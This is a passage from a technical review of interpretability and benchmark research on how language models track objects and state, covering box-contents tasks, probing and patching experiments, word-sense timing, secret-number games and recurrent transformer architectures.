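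In lists of 20, the place alone decided the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There it often led to a neighbouring group, and the model relied more on the name or the pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the score of the item in group i as

score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · 1(i = l) + w₃ · 1(i = r).

Here p, l and r are the groups that the place, the name and the pointer indicate. N is a bell curve centred on p that is wider in the middle of the list, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The resulting probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to those of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, where 1 means identical. Always choosing the group at p scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. The bell curve alone scored about 0.76, so much of the improvement comes from spreading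 probability to groups near p.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates the order and the name within the queries and keys, where attention would have to compare them.

### Stored links and late retrieval

The model forms these links before it reads the question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also edited the vectors at the names and objects in the list, and this redirected the answers almost as reliably as editing the final token. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues suggest that training produces this storage because a model reads a story without information about which questions will follow, so it helps to keep addresses alongside anything that might matter later.

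However, the model retrieves a fact only when it reaches the question, and some of the difficulty arises only then. Looking up a group by its place works well for the tenth group in a list of ten, but poorly for the groups around the tenth in a list of twenty. The vectors stored for the first ten groups are the same in both lists, so the later groups can interfere only when the model searches the list.

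The model stores a partial result at each clause. The vector at the first "1" helps the model find the peach, but the experiments don't show that the vector also contains the apple's location, as a full state would. They also don't show how the model arrives at "second". It could add one to the previous tag or compare the clause with all the earlier ones.

These texts also never change a fact after stating it, so the model never has to revise a link. If the text later moved the peach to Box 0, the model would have to combine the old link with the new event at some later token. Tang found that this combining happens only once the question is known.

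## Boxes whose contents change: what language models do with put, remove and move

Once a text moves an object, a model can no longer rely on the opening description to say where it is. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, built a test around such changes. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes and then gives up to 12 instructions to put an object into a box, remove one, or move one to another box. Here is a shortened example, in the wording that later experiments used:

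The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1, and the jar is in Box 2. Put the bell into Box 1. Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2. Box 1 contains the

The model should name the peach, the bell and the apple, in any order.

Kim and Schuster wanted a stricter test than the beaker texts of Li, Nye and Andreas. They found that 87.6% of the beaker states in that experiment were either unchanged from the start or empty, and a single word such as "drain" can reveal that a beaker is empty. On the other 12.4%, the probe was right only 3.1% of the time, so the probe's overall score is poor evidence of tracking. They therefore reported accuracy on the boxes separately according to how many times each box had changed.

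GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description, but one GPT-3.5 model still listed a box's contents correctly in more than a quarter of cases after seven changes. The GPT-3.5 models had trained on large amounts of code, and Kim and Schuster suspected that this explained the difference. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested this by comparing open models with versions that had trained further on code. The extra code clearly helped the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but did little for smaller Llama 2 and Gemma models. Further training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama, was right 64.9% of the time when at least one instruction had changed the box's contents.

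Code may help with this format more than with tracking in general. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) used short, natural-sounding stories and asked where one object ended up. A model with 410 million parameters matched their human participants, who chose the right place 79.3% of the time, and models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect. However, answering their question requires only the object's latest move, while listing a box's contents requires checking everything that has gone in or out. Format also matters in StateBench (*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*), where pretrained models did much better on sequences of assignments when they were written in the style of a well-known memory test than when they were written as edits to spreadsheet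 cells.

### Whether models update the boxes as they read

Tang, Zhao and colleagues studied the internals of Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, which can all do the boxes task to some degree. They tested two pairs of competing hypotheses, mainly with linear probes on the vector at the final "the".

| Hypothesis | What probes should find | Result in CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| The model keeps all the boxes up to date as it reads | The location of every object | Under 30% correct, with chance at about 12% |
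| The model works out only the queried box, once it reads the question | Which objects are in that box | Nearly 90% correct, with chance at about 50% |
| At the question, the model applies the instructions one by one in successive layers | Earlier contents of the box in lower layers, final contents in higher ones | No such order |
| At the question, the model combines the instructions in parallel | Earlier and final contents at about the same layers, the earlier ones less accurately | Consistent with this |

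They trained 100 probes, one per object, to classify the object's location as one of the seven boxes or "not present". For the queried box, they trained 100 yes-or-no probes to predict its contents. The accuracies in the table count only objects that the text mentions, because a probe could score well on the others by always predicting "not present". Another set of probes could identify which objects the text had mentioned. The final position therefore has some information about the objects in the other boxes, but apparently not which box each one is in.

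In the example, Box 1 first holds the peach, then the peach and the bell, and finally the peach, the bell and the apple. If the model applied the instructions one layer after another, "peach and bell" should become readable at an earlier layer than the full list. Tang and colleagues found no such progression in CodeLlama or Llama-3.1-70B, even though they included only cases where the model answered correctly.

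A model might also store a box's new contents at each instruction that changes them, before any question is asked. Tang and colleagues probed for these contents at the box numbers in the instructions. In CodeLlama, the probes found 29% of the objects that were in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were correct. At the final "the", these figures were 63% and 57%. The model evidently works out the contents at the question, though even there the probes are less reliable than "nearly 90%" suggests.

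### Put adds another link

When no box's contents change, attention heads use the box number to locate the object in the list and then copy the word. Tang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that retrieve an object from the opening description, such as the peach, and the heads that retrieve an object added by a put instruction, such as the bell.

In CodeLlama, the two sets shared many of the heads that work at the end of the text, but few of those that work at the box numbers. The heads that first link an object to its box were mostly different, but when the researchers replaced this group in one circuit with the matching group from the other, the circuit still retrieved the object well. Both circuits also pass on the object's place through the same directions in the residual stream. A put instruction therefore seems to work like one more statement about where something is,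 without revising what the model stored earlier.

CodeLlama's mistakes are easier to explain if the model retrieves each object separately than if it has a finished list of the box's contents. After a single put instruction, it began its answer with a correct object 91% of the time but gave the complete contents only about 19% of the time. It often listed only the original objects or only the new ones, and rarely both.

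### Remove hides an object everywhere

Removing something is harder, because the statement that the jar is in Box 2 remains in the text. Tang and colleagues compared the model's scores for each possible next word with and without a removal instruction. Adding the instruction raised the scores of most objects in the text, but the removed object's score rose least, so it fell in the ranking. It also fell, but by less, when the instruction was about a different box from the one in the question.

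The researchers then trained probes to detect, for each pair of object and box, whether the object was absent, present or removed. Within a removal instruction, probes could detect this "remove tag" both at the object's name and at the box number, most clearly around layers 5 to 10. To find out which copy the model uses, the researchers erased the tag at each place separately. When they erased it at the word "jar", the model named the jar again. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect, even when they erased it in many layers or pushed the vector towards "present".

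The tag that affects the answer therefore marks the jar as removed without tying it to Box 2. For put instructions, the important information is mainly at the box number. A move seems to do both, adding a remove tag to the apple and a new link at Box 1. The tag should also make the model less likely to list the apple in its new box, so the new link presumably has to outweigh it.

In the standard texts, a tag that hides an object everywhere causes no errors, because no object is in two boxes at once. Models without code training, such as Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, also suppressed objects removed from other boxes, so the shortcut is probably not a by-product of training on code. The tags also do not build up into a record of the whole situation. Tang and colleagues trained probes to read the status of all earlier pairs at each new instruction, and the probes did little better than chance.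 The researchers could not identify the heads that use the tag, and they suspect that a weaker mechanism tied to the box also exists.

### Three texts that should defeat the tag

If removal does not depend on the box, a model should fail in situations that the original test did not include. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such situations.

| Situation | Example | Failures, CodeLlama-13B | Failures, Llama-3.1-70B |
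|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. An instruction removes it from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain the hat. | 84% | 49% |
| Same object in two boxes | Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. An instruction removes the one in Box 0. Box 3 should still contain a pill. | 56% | 27% |
| Object put back | One instruction removes the peach from Box 1, and another puts it in Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach. | 62% | 1% |

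In the failed cases, they erased the remove tag at the object's name in a single layer and checked whether the model now named the object. At the best layer, this repaired 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's when the removal was from the wrong box. When the same object was in two boxes, it repaired 73% of CodeLlama's failures and 74% of Llama's.

The texts with two pills are the better test. An instruction to take a hat out of a box that never held it contradicts the description, so a human reader might also conclude that the narrator had mixed up the boxes and the hat was gone. But nothing is odd about two boxes that each contain a pill. CodeLlama often leaves objects out of its answers anyway, so the failure rates alone could overstate the tag's effect, but the repairs show that the tag caused most of these failures.

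When an instruction put the object back, erasing the tag repaired only 24% of CodeLlama's failures. Tang and colleagues point out that the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right, which erasing a tag can't fix. Llama failed in only about three of its 300 texts, so its 50% repair rate means little.

Llama's success with returned objects doesn't fit a removal tag that permanently hides an object in every box. Linking each removal to its box may be part of the explanation, since the peach left Box 1 and the question is about Box 0. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Llama ignored the box in about half of the wrong-box texts. Llama may also give more weight to the latest instruction about an object, or a put instruction may outweigh a removal tag regardless of their order. Texts that put the peach into Box 0 and then remove it would help to distinguish these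 last two explanations, because a model in which the put instruction always outweighs the tag would still name the peach. Neither requires an updated record of the boxes, because the model could compare the two instructions when it reaches the question.

### Why the shuffling models behaved differently

Li and colleagues trained models on permutations and found that they merged successive shuffles from layer to layer. Tang and colleagues found nothing similar in the boxes task, and suspect that the main reason is the wording of the texts. The texts name every object that an instruction affects, so a model can collect the candidate objects by finding their names, without tracking what each box held after each step.

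An instruction such as "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2" rules out this shortcut. Kim and Schuster fine-tuned T5, a smaller model, until it was nearly perfect on the standard texts. It did slightly worse when trained and tested on texts that included such instructions, and almost all its mistakes were on these instructions. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) describes a harder version in which no move names its objects and only half the boxes contain anything. Each object then moves more often, which makes the chains of dependent steps longer. This version would be a good task for testing whether models update state incrementally.

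But naming can't be the whole explanation. The swap instruction in Oh and Demberg's texts doesn't name the objects either, yet their models applied it only at the question. Copying vectors from another text affected the answer more at the colon just before the answer than at the full stop after the swap. The object itself came directly from its original mention. In Gemma-2-9B, a circuit of 38 of the 672 attention heads was enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

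A model can easily handle a single swap late, since it only has to look up the other box. But training may matter more than wording. Li and colleagues' models had to have the arrangement ready at every token, whereas a language model learns only to predict the next word. Most words in a story don't depend on the contents of every box. Tang and colleagues also suggest that models tend to compute only what the current goal requires.

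### What the probes could have missed

A linear probe on one vector would miss a state that the model spreads over several positions. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In its stories, Mary might pick up a football in one sentence and walk to the garden in the next, which moves the football although the second sentence doesn't mention it. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's vector at the end of each sentence located objects correctly only 42.0% of the time.

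Liu then trained a decoder to read changes in people's locations and possessions from each sentence's vector and carry the results forward. Combined with a fixed rule that an object goes wherever its holder goes, the decoder reached 97.3% accuracy using only the text so far. The same kind of nonlinear network reached only 46.2% when applied to each sentence separately. The model's vectors therefore contain enough information to reconstruct the situation, but the decoder accumulated the changes. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' account, in which the model stores separate events as it reads and combines them later.

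Their probes for updated contents at the instructions read only the top layer, whose output later positions can't use. If a model stored a box's new contents for later use, it would have to do so in a lower layer, and the contents might no longer be readable at the top. The probes for the location of every object also had few positive examples to learn from, since there were only about 5,000 sentences and any one object was rarely in any one box. Low accuracy in such a probe is weaker evidence than a failed edit would be.

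Most of the detailed evidence also comes from a model that is bad at the task. Without worked examples in the prompt, CodeLlama listed a box's contents correctly in 1% to 23% of cases, depending on the number of changes. Llama was correct in 26% to 56% of cases without examples and 57% to 91% with two. The researchers ran their probes without examples, but they found signs that examples can change how the models handle removal. The models might do more updating in the conditions where they perform best.

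The question also always comes last. If "What will be in Box 1?" came before the story, a model could pick out the instructions that matter and keep a list for that box alone. Probing the same texts with the question at the start would show whether the models can't update a state as they read or just don't need to when the question comes last.

### Newer models

CodeLlama dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, and tests of newer models have mostly measured only their answers. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, asked 18 models for one person's score after several people had gained, lost or exchanged points. With three to seven updates and no space to write out the steps, the models averaged 31.7% accuracy. GPT-5.2 answered 56 of 60 questions correctly, while some other models scored badly partly because their answers exceeded the length limit. With at least 50 updates, no model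 exceeded 10% accuracy. When the prompt asked for written steps on the short sequences, average accuracy rose to 88.0%.

A model could answer these questions without step-by-step tracking by gathering the relevant updates at the end, because one person's gains and losses add up to the same total in any order.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks where order does matter, among them a long version of Mira's cup game and a task with piles of coins that grow, shrink and change places. Models including GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were given texts of 512,000 tokens and could reason in writing but not run code. They were often no better than simple baselines on these two tasks, although they were almost perfect at finding facts in long texts. This gap resembles the one between overwriting and swaps in StateBench.

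These results could come from a model that retrieves well but updates badly, or from one that carries a state forward but loses track of it after thousands of events. Tang and colleagues' texts with two pills would be more informative, because leaving out the second pill points to a particular shortcut. Researchers can also run that test without access to a model's internal vectors.

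## Partial results kept at earlier tokens: punctuation, word senses and secret numbers

The language models in the box experiments stored separate facts as they read and combined them when they reached the question. Models also store results that take more computation than storing a single fact, such as the mood of a clause or the sense of an ambiguous word. Later positions can read these results, but sometimes the model computes them too late to help. When a model writes that it has thought of a secret number, it may not have stored one.

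### Commas that hold the sentiment of a clause

Consider a story like this:

John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible. Mark loves parties, and attends them whenever possible. One day, they were invited to a gala. John feels very

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) uses a prompt that includes "John hates parties" and should continue with "nervous", not "excited". Key attention heads in Pythia-2.8B attend mainly to the comma after that phrase, although a model could find the answer by looking back at "hates". A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the heads must be reading something that the model has stored there.

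To measure how much the model relies on the commas, the researchers replaced attention's value vectors with those from a story in which the preferences were reversed. They also froze the attention weights so that the model could not stop attending to the commas. The score was how strongly the model favored the right word over the wrong one.

| Value vectors replaced | Change in the right word's lead |
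|---|---|
| The whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| Only the words before the comma | −38% |
| Only the comma | −37% |

The comma mattered about as much as all the words before it. In another version, each phrase ended with a full stop, followed by irrelevant text, for example about a red hat. Without the irrelevant text, replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22.

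Tigges and colleagues found the same thing in real film reviews that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly. When they removed the sentiment direction from the vectors at every token, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%, almost half of the full drop.

These summaries are stored partial results, and the model's answers depend on them. But each one describes a clause that has already ended, and the experiments don't show whether the comma in Mark's sentence also holds information about John, as a running state would.

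### Models that rely less on punctuation

Not every model seems to store summaries this way. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma on short logic puzzles, such as whether Harry is round, given that he is tall and tall people are round. They then set vectors in one layer to zero, either at the full stops and question mark or everywhere else. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, the vectors at the punctuation were both necessary and sufficient for good accuracy. This was true of only one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's.

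The GPT-2 result is partly unsurprising, because the question mark is the last token of the prompt, and a causal model has to gather whatever it needs for the answer there. In the last five layers, the question mark alone was enough.

In a more informative test, Chauhan and colleagues took the vector at the first full stop, after "Ben is purple", and used it to replace the one after "Dave is nice" in another prompt. They then asked whether Ben was purple. DeepSeek answered as if the prompt had contained the sentence about Ben about 60% of the time when the swap was at layer 4, but only about 20% of the time at other layers. The swap also affected GPT-2 most at layer 4, but it hardly affected Gemma. By that layer, swapping the words of the first sentence had lost much of its effect in GPT-2 and DeepSeek, which suggests that the words' content had moved to the full stop. The researchers suspect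 that Gemma differs because it has a longer context window or because it was trained on a larger model's outputs, but they didn't test either explanation.

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained copies of several models to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors at a single token. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation and words like "the", and worst from nouns. When they deleted the punctuation from test questions, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 43.0% to 41.9% on an academic multiple-choice test and from 38.8% to 35.9% on a test with long texts. These drops are small and could simply reflect that models rarely see text without punctuation.

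### A word sense that arrives too late

In an example from Mozer and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash was told that Fred took the day off, got out his fishing pole and drove to the bank. When asked about footwear, it advised against sandals because Fred was going to a river bank. When asked whether he would find an ATM at this bank, it answered that this was highly likely.

*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) explains such errors as a race between two processes that run through the same layers. One works out what "bank" means, and the other reads "bank" to answer the question.

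At the word "bank", the shallow layers represent a mixture of the two senses. The river sense becomes dominant only in deeper layers, after attention has brought in information about the fishing pole. Suppose this happens in layer 6. Later tokens can't read the resolved sense before layer 7, because information moves only upwards through the layers. Until then, the tokens of the question have access only to the mixture, and the word "ATM" favours the financial sense. If the model has largely settled on "yes" by the time the river sense becomes readable, the correct sense no longer affects the answer.

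Lepori and colleagues tested this mainly on Gemma-2-9B. A typical prompt mentioned a fishing rod and a bank, then asked whether the bank was a geographical feature. A second version asked whether it was a financial institution. The model had to get both right, and guessing would do so 25% of the time. It did very well on the bare prompts but got only half of the pairs right when the prompts also included three irrelevant sentences from Wikipedia.

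To see when the model settles on a sense of an ambiguous word, researchers copied the word's vector from one layer into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe it. In a text about a source of water, the model described "spring" as a programming framework at layer 0, the season at layer 6 and a natural source of water at layer 8. When the text included irrelevant sentences, the correct sense appeared at higher layers.

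Other tests showed at what depth new information stops reaching the question. Blocking attention to the sentence about the fishing rod lowered accuracy, and blocking attention to the irrelevant sentences raised it. Both effects appeared only when attention was blocked in roughly the first half of the layers. The model's internal predictions for questions it would get right also diverged from those for questions it would get wrong at around layer 20, near the middle of the network.

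Lepori and colleagues tested the race most directly with backpatching. They copied the vector at "bank" from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the finished sense would be available to the question's tokens in time. Accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points. But the copied vector went through some layers twice, so the extra computation could have caused the improvement. When they repeated the test with the copied vector held constant until it reached its original layer, accuracy improved by about as much.

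These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted a success if any pair worked. No single pair helped nearly as much. But random noise, also tried many times, helped only slightly. The results also held in Llama-2-13B and in a smaller Gemma model. Lateness doesn't explain every error, since in some failures the model didn't seem to reach the right sense at any layer.

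The bank example involves only two dependent steps, far fewer than the network has layers, so a state can become hard to use long before it reaches the top layer. Mozer and colleagues say that newer and more powerful models make this error much less often, although the constraint behind it remains.

### Hangman without a word

Context determines the sense of "bank", but a hangman host is supposed to choose its word freely. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (*LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, 2026) tested whether a model that says it has chosen a word has actually done so. The model hosted the game while a program guessed letters. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of five others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. All five candidates fitted the game so far, and one was the revealed word.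 The model passed if it confirmed only the revealed word.

The researchers also ran a medical version, in which the model played a patient with a secret condition. All four models reason in hidden text before they reply, and the researchers either discarded this text after each turn or kept it. Each figure in the table comes from 50 games.

| Games passed | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
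|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, reasoning discarded | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Hangman, reasoning kept | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Diagnosis, reasoning discarded | 2% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Diagnosis, reasoning kept | 66% | 54% | 16% | 82% |

Systems that rewrote a short private note after every turn passed 76% to 100% of hangman games, about as many as systems that kept all their reasoning. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve information already public in the conversation, never passed more than 14%.

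### Consistent answers without a secret

Baldelli and colleagues needed the branches because a host can give consistent answers without having a secret number. Suppose a player is guessing a number from 1 to 100, and the host hasn't chosen one but says "lower" to 60 and "higher" to 40. The numbers 41 to 59 are still possible, and the host will never contradict itself as long as each answer leaves at least one possible number.

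Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, show that a host that keeps no secret number between turns can be indistinguishable from an honest one, which keeps the same number throughout the game. At each turn, the first host uses the whole conversation to work out which numbers are still possible, picks one at random, answers as if it were the secret, and then forgets it. In their simulations of Bulls and Cows, a game about guessing five-digit numbers, players needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host.

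In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose one of ten numbers and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they asked the model in a separate branch of the conversation which number it had chosen. The number it gave changed in 43% of turns, even though its answers in the main conversation never contradicted each other.

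### Whether a choice could be stored unwritten

Baldelli and colleagues also argue that a host that sees only the public conversation can't keep a fixed secret while that conversation still allows more than one answer. If two words still fit, the host sees the same conversation whichever one is the secret, so its next reply has the same probabilities. Kocakir and Ugurdag add that the key-value cache doesn't help because the model computes it from the same tokens.

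This rules out a random choice that the model never writes down, but not a choice that follows from the visible text. A host that always picks "planet", the word gpt-oss-120b most often gives when asked to reveal its choice, could play a whole game consistently. A transformer could also derive a word from the exact wording of its opening message, store it in the cached vectors and read it back each turn, as Pythia reads sentiment from a comma. So far, it seems models mostly don't do this.

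*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Its later answers were spread across all ten. A choice derived from the text would be the same each time for the same text, so the spread suggests that the model hadn't made one. When the prompt named a secret option, that option received about 99.9% of the answer probability. The paper notes that the test doesn't show that models can't retain a hidden choice.

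Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a different check in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model has a number, its probabilities of answering "yes" must add up to 1. For 11 of the models, they added up to less than 0.05, so these models almost always answered "no", whichever number they were asked about. One version of GPT-4o had a total close to 1 with ten numbers to choose from, but its total was 2.18 with three numbers and 0.08 with twenty. If it had fixed on a number each time, all three totals would have been about 1.

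Contradictions over a long game are weaker evidence that the model hasn't stored a secret. Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to think of an object and compare it with others by weight, size and so on. It answered 250 questions without contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games. But when they named the object in every question and supplied the correct rankings, that share rose only to 27.5%, so the lack of a secret can't explain most of the failures.

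### Models that reason in hidden text

A model that reasons before it replies can write its secret in its reasoning, but many chat systems delete this reasoning after each turn. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues saw Gemini 3 change its secret word as a result. Its reasoning summary showed that it had chosen "GALAXY", but when the user guessed the letter A, the next summary showed "JUNGLE" and the model replied that there was no A. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning by default, and OpenAI lets developers keep it too.

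In the newest test, on 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows against ChatGPT Voice. In every game, it said it had picked a number, then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the player guessed that number, ChatGPT said only two digits were in the right place. OpenAI doesn't document whether the voice product keeps its reasoning between turns, so the result may not apply to current text models that keep it.

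A model may fail to use a secret even when the secret stays in its input. Mozer and colleagues describe a number game in which Gemini 3 chose 42 in its hidden reasoning and correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60. The user then guessed 42, and the model answered "lower" again, although Mozer and colleagues say the number was still in its input.

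## Architectures that feed late-layer results to later tokens

In the fishing story, the model computed the river sense of "bank" in a high layer, too late for the tokens of the question to use it. A feedback connection carries a late-layer result at one position to early layers at a later position. It would make the river sense available sooner and remove the limit of one layer per update. Small networks with such connections have tracked shuffled objects over sequences eight times longer than those they trained on. In language models, the main reported benefits are lower prediction error and better benchmark scores, which are weak evidence that the models carry a state.

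### The Feedback Transformer

Angela Fan and colleagues introduced the Feedback Transformer in 2020. Instead of separate cache entries for every layer, it keeps a single memory vector for each finished position,

m(t) = w₀ h(0, t) + w₁ h(1, t) + … + w_L h(L, t),

where L is the number of layers and training sets the weights w. Every layer at every later position can attend to these memory vectors.

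A two-layer network of this kind can follow the cup story one swap at a time. At the first swap, layer 1 computes "middle", which becomes part of that position's memory vector. At the second swap, layer 1 reads "middle" from memory and computes "right". At the third, it reads "right" and computes "left". Layer 1 does every update, so the network can follow a story of any length.

These architectures are slow to train. The whole training text is available from the start, so an ordinary transformer can run layer 1 at all positions at once, then layer 2, and so on. A 20-layer model processes 2,048 tokens in 20 steps. With feedback, layer 1 at position 2 can't start until the top layer at position 1 has finished, so the same text takes 20 × 2,048 = 40,960 sequential steps. The amount of arithmetic is similar, but graphics processors are fast only when they can do much of it in parallel. Reading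 a long prompt slows down for the same reason. Generating text doesn't, because an ordinary transformer also has to finish each token before starting the next.

Mozer and colleagues argue that a design that can carry a state indefinitely under an arbitrary update rule cannot process all positions in parallel during training. Gated DeltaNet and its relatives can do so only because they restrict the update to a matrix multiplication.

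Several later designs update the state once per block of tokens, which reduces the number of sequential steps. Staircase attention (2021) processes each new chunk of text together with its own output for earlier chunks. In the original experiments, it solved tracking tasks that ordinary transformers could not. Block-recurrent transformers (2022) keep a set of state vectors and revise them after every block. The Recurrent Memory Transformer (2022) adds special memory tokens to each segment and passes their final vectors to the next segment as input. With blocks of 512 tokens, a text of 2,048 tokens takes four passes through the network instead of 2,048, but the usual depth limit still applies within each block. Block-recurrent transformers and the Recurrent Memory Transformer were mainly meant for long texts, so their results provide less evidence about tracking.

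### Recurrence in depth, in step or in both

Mozer and colleagues sort recurrent transformers by two properties. The first is whether information travels from deep layers back to shallow ones (recurrence in depth), from one position to the next within a layer (recurrence in step), or both. The second is how many tokens the network takes in per recurrent step, where a recurrent step is one that must wait for the previous one even during training.

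Recurrence alone isn't enough for tracking. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times over the whole text, are recurrent in depth, but a state still moves up through the repeated layers until none are left. Recirculation, a 2026 method by Mozer and others, avoids this although it is also recurrent only in depth. According to *Write Back the Δ* (2026), it writes the vector from a deep layer of a trained language model back into a shallower one, without changing the weights. Mozer and colleagues describe doing this at all earlier positions each time a new token arrives. The low layers at the new position can therefore read vectors that already contain results from high layers.

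| Path | Several tokens per step | One token per step | Several steps per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Looped transformers | Recirculation | No known example |
| Step | Block-recurrent transformers | Mamba, DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | DeltaProduct |
| Depth and step | Recurrent Memory Transformer | Feedback Transformer | Models with continuous thoughts |

### Tests on shuffled objects

*Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) studies a video version of the cup game using a model with eight attention layers and three Gated DeltaNet layers between each attention layer and the next. The researchers used linear probes to find the first layer from which they could read the ball's position after each swap. In the version without added recurrence, that layer moved one attention layer deeper about every two swaps, and after about ten swaps they could not read the position from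 any layer. This steady shift looks much more like updating the state one swap at a time than like the merging in Li and colleagues' text models.

Running the model twice, as a looped transformer does, added depth but scored only 57.4% on MET-Bench, a tracking test. Passing the attention layers' outputs forward after each group of video frames scored 91.0% to 100% on the four tests in the comparison. The paper lists this method as using 2.5 times the baseline's computation, against about 50 times for passing outputs forward at every token. Allowing negative eigenvalues in the Gated DeltaNet layers was also enough to solve MET-Bench without this feedback.

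Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, tested feedback at every token on text-like sequences. Their network divides its eight layers into a lower group, the encoder, which processes all known tokens in parallel, and an upper group, the decoder, which goes through them in order. Leaving out a normalisation step, the decoder's input at token t is

uₜ = eₜ + 0.1 gₜ ⊙ W sₜ₋₁,

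where eₜ is the encoder's output, sₜ₋₁ is the decoder's final vector at the previous token, W is a learned matrix, and gₜ is a gate that decides, entry by entry, how much to let through. The decoder turns uₜ into sₜ. This has the form of incremental tracking, though the decoder can also attend to the encoder's outputs for the whole text and to its own vectors for the last few tokens.

The networks trained on strings of up to 40 binary digits for the parity task, and on sequences of 32 operations for the task with five shuffled objects, where each operation swapped two objects or left the row unchanged. Zhang and colleagues varied how often the decoder received feedback. The results below are averages over three training runs with four encoder and four decoder layers.

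| Feedback | Parity of 64 digits | Arrangement after 64 operations |
|---|---|---|
| At every token | 100% | 100% |
| Every four tokens | 99.0% | 19.6% |
| None | 50.2% (chance) | About 1% (chance) |

After 256 operations, eight times its training length, the network with feedback at every token still gave the right arrangement 97.3% of the time. An ordinary eight-layer transformer was right 0.85% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. To stay accurate at that length, the feedback network has to apply much the same update repeatedly, and removing the feedback eliminated this ability. Together, these results are strong evidence that the network carries a state forward. At 512 operations, its accuracy dropped to 55.7% and varied widely between runs.

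Networks with one decoder layer were at chance after 256 operations, and accuracy rose with each added decoder layer up to four. Combining a swap with the current arrangement therefore seems to take several layers, even when the previous arrangement is available at the bottom layer. Networks with feedback every four tokens also did poorly, which suggests that block-wise designs lose something important. Eight layers are enough in principle to handle four swaps at a time, but the networks didn't learn a method that worked on longer sequences.

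Feedback also failed on a closely related task in which the operations could be any of the 120 rearrangements of five objects. Every version of the network stayed near chance, though longer training might have helped, since the networks had seen only about a million sequences. Zhang and Li's transformers with feedback were similarly unreliable, so feedback makes incremental updating possible but doesn't ensure that a network will learn it.

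*T²MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with all 120 rearrangements. Its design, the Transformer with Temporal Middle-Layer Recurrence, passes a vector from a deeper layer at one token to an earlier layer at the next. In the paper's test, the prompt begins with a list that assigns a random four-letter code to each possible arrangement. The model then has to give the arrangement and its code after each of up to 32 operations. An LSTM struggles because the list doesn't fit in its memory, and a four-layer transformer struggles because a four-layer scan covers only 16 operations.

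A four-layer T²MLR model was almost always right at the trained lengths after 150,000 training steps. The LSTM and the ordinary transformer had not learned the task after 400,000 steps. At lengths beyond 32, T²MLR got fewer complete sequences right, though it still predicted many individual tokens correctly. The result shows that a network can combine a carried state with retrieval from the text, and a story about moving objects would often require both.

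### Making feedback affordable

Zhang and colleagues trained their small networks with the exact recurrence, token by token, which is too slow for larger models. *The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the recurrence exact but reorganises the computation. Each layer stores keys and values computed from its own output instead of its input. Layer 3 can therefore read its own output from the previous position, which makes this recurrence in step. At the current position, that output doesn't exist yet, so the layer uses a temporary key and value and replaces them afterwards.

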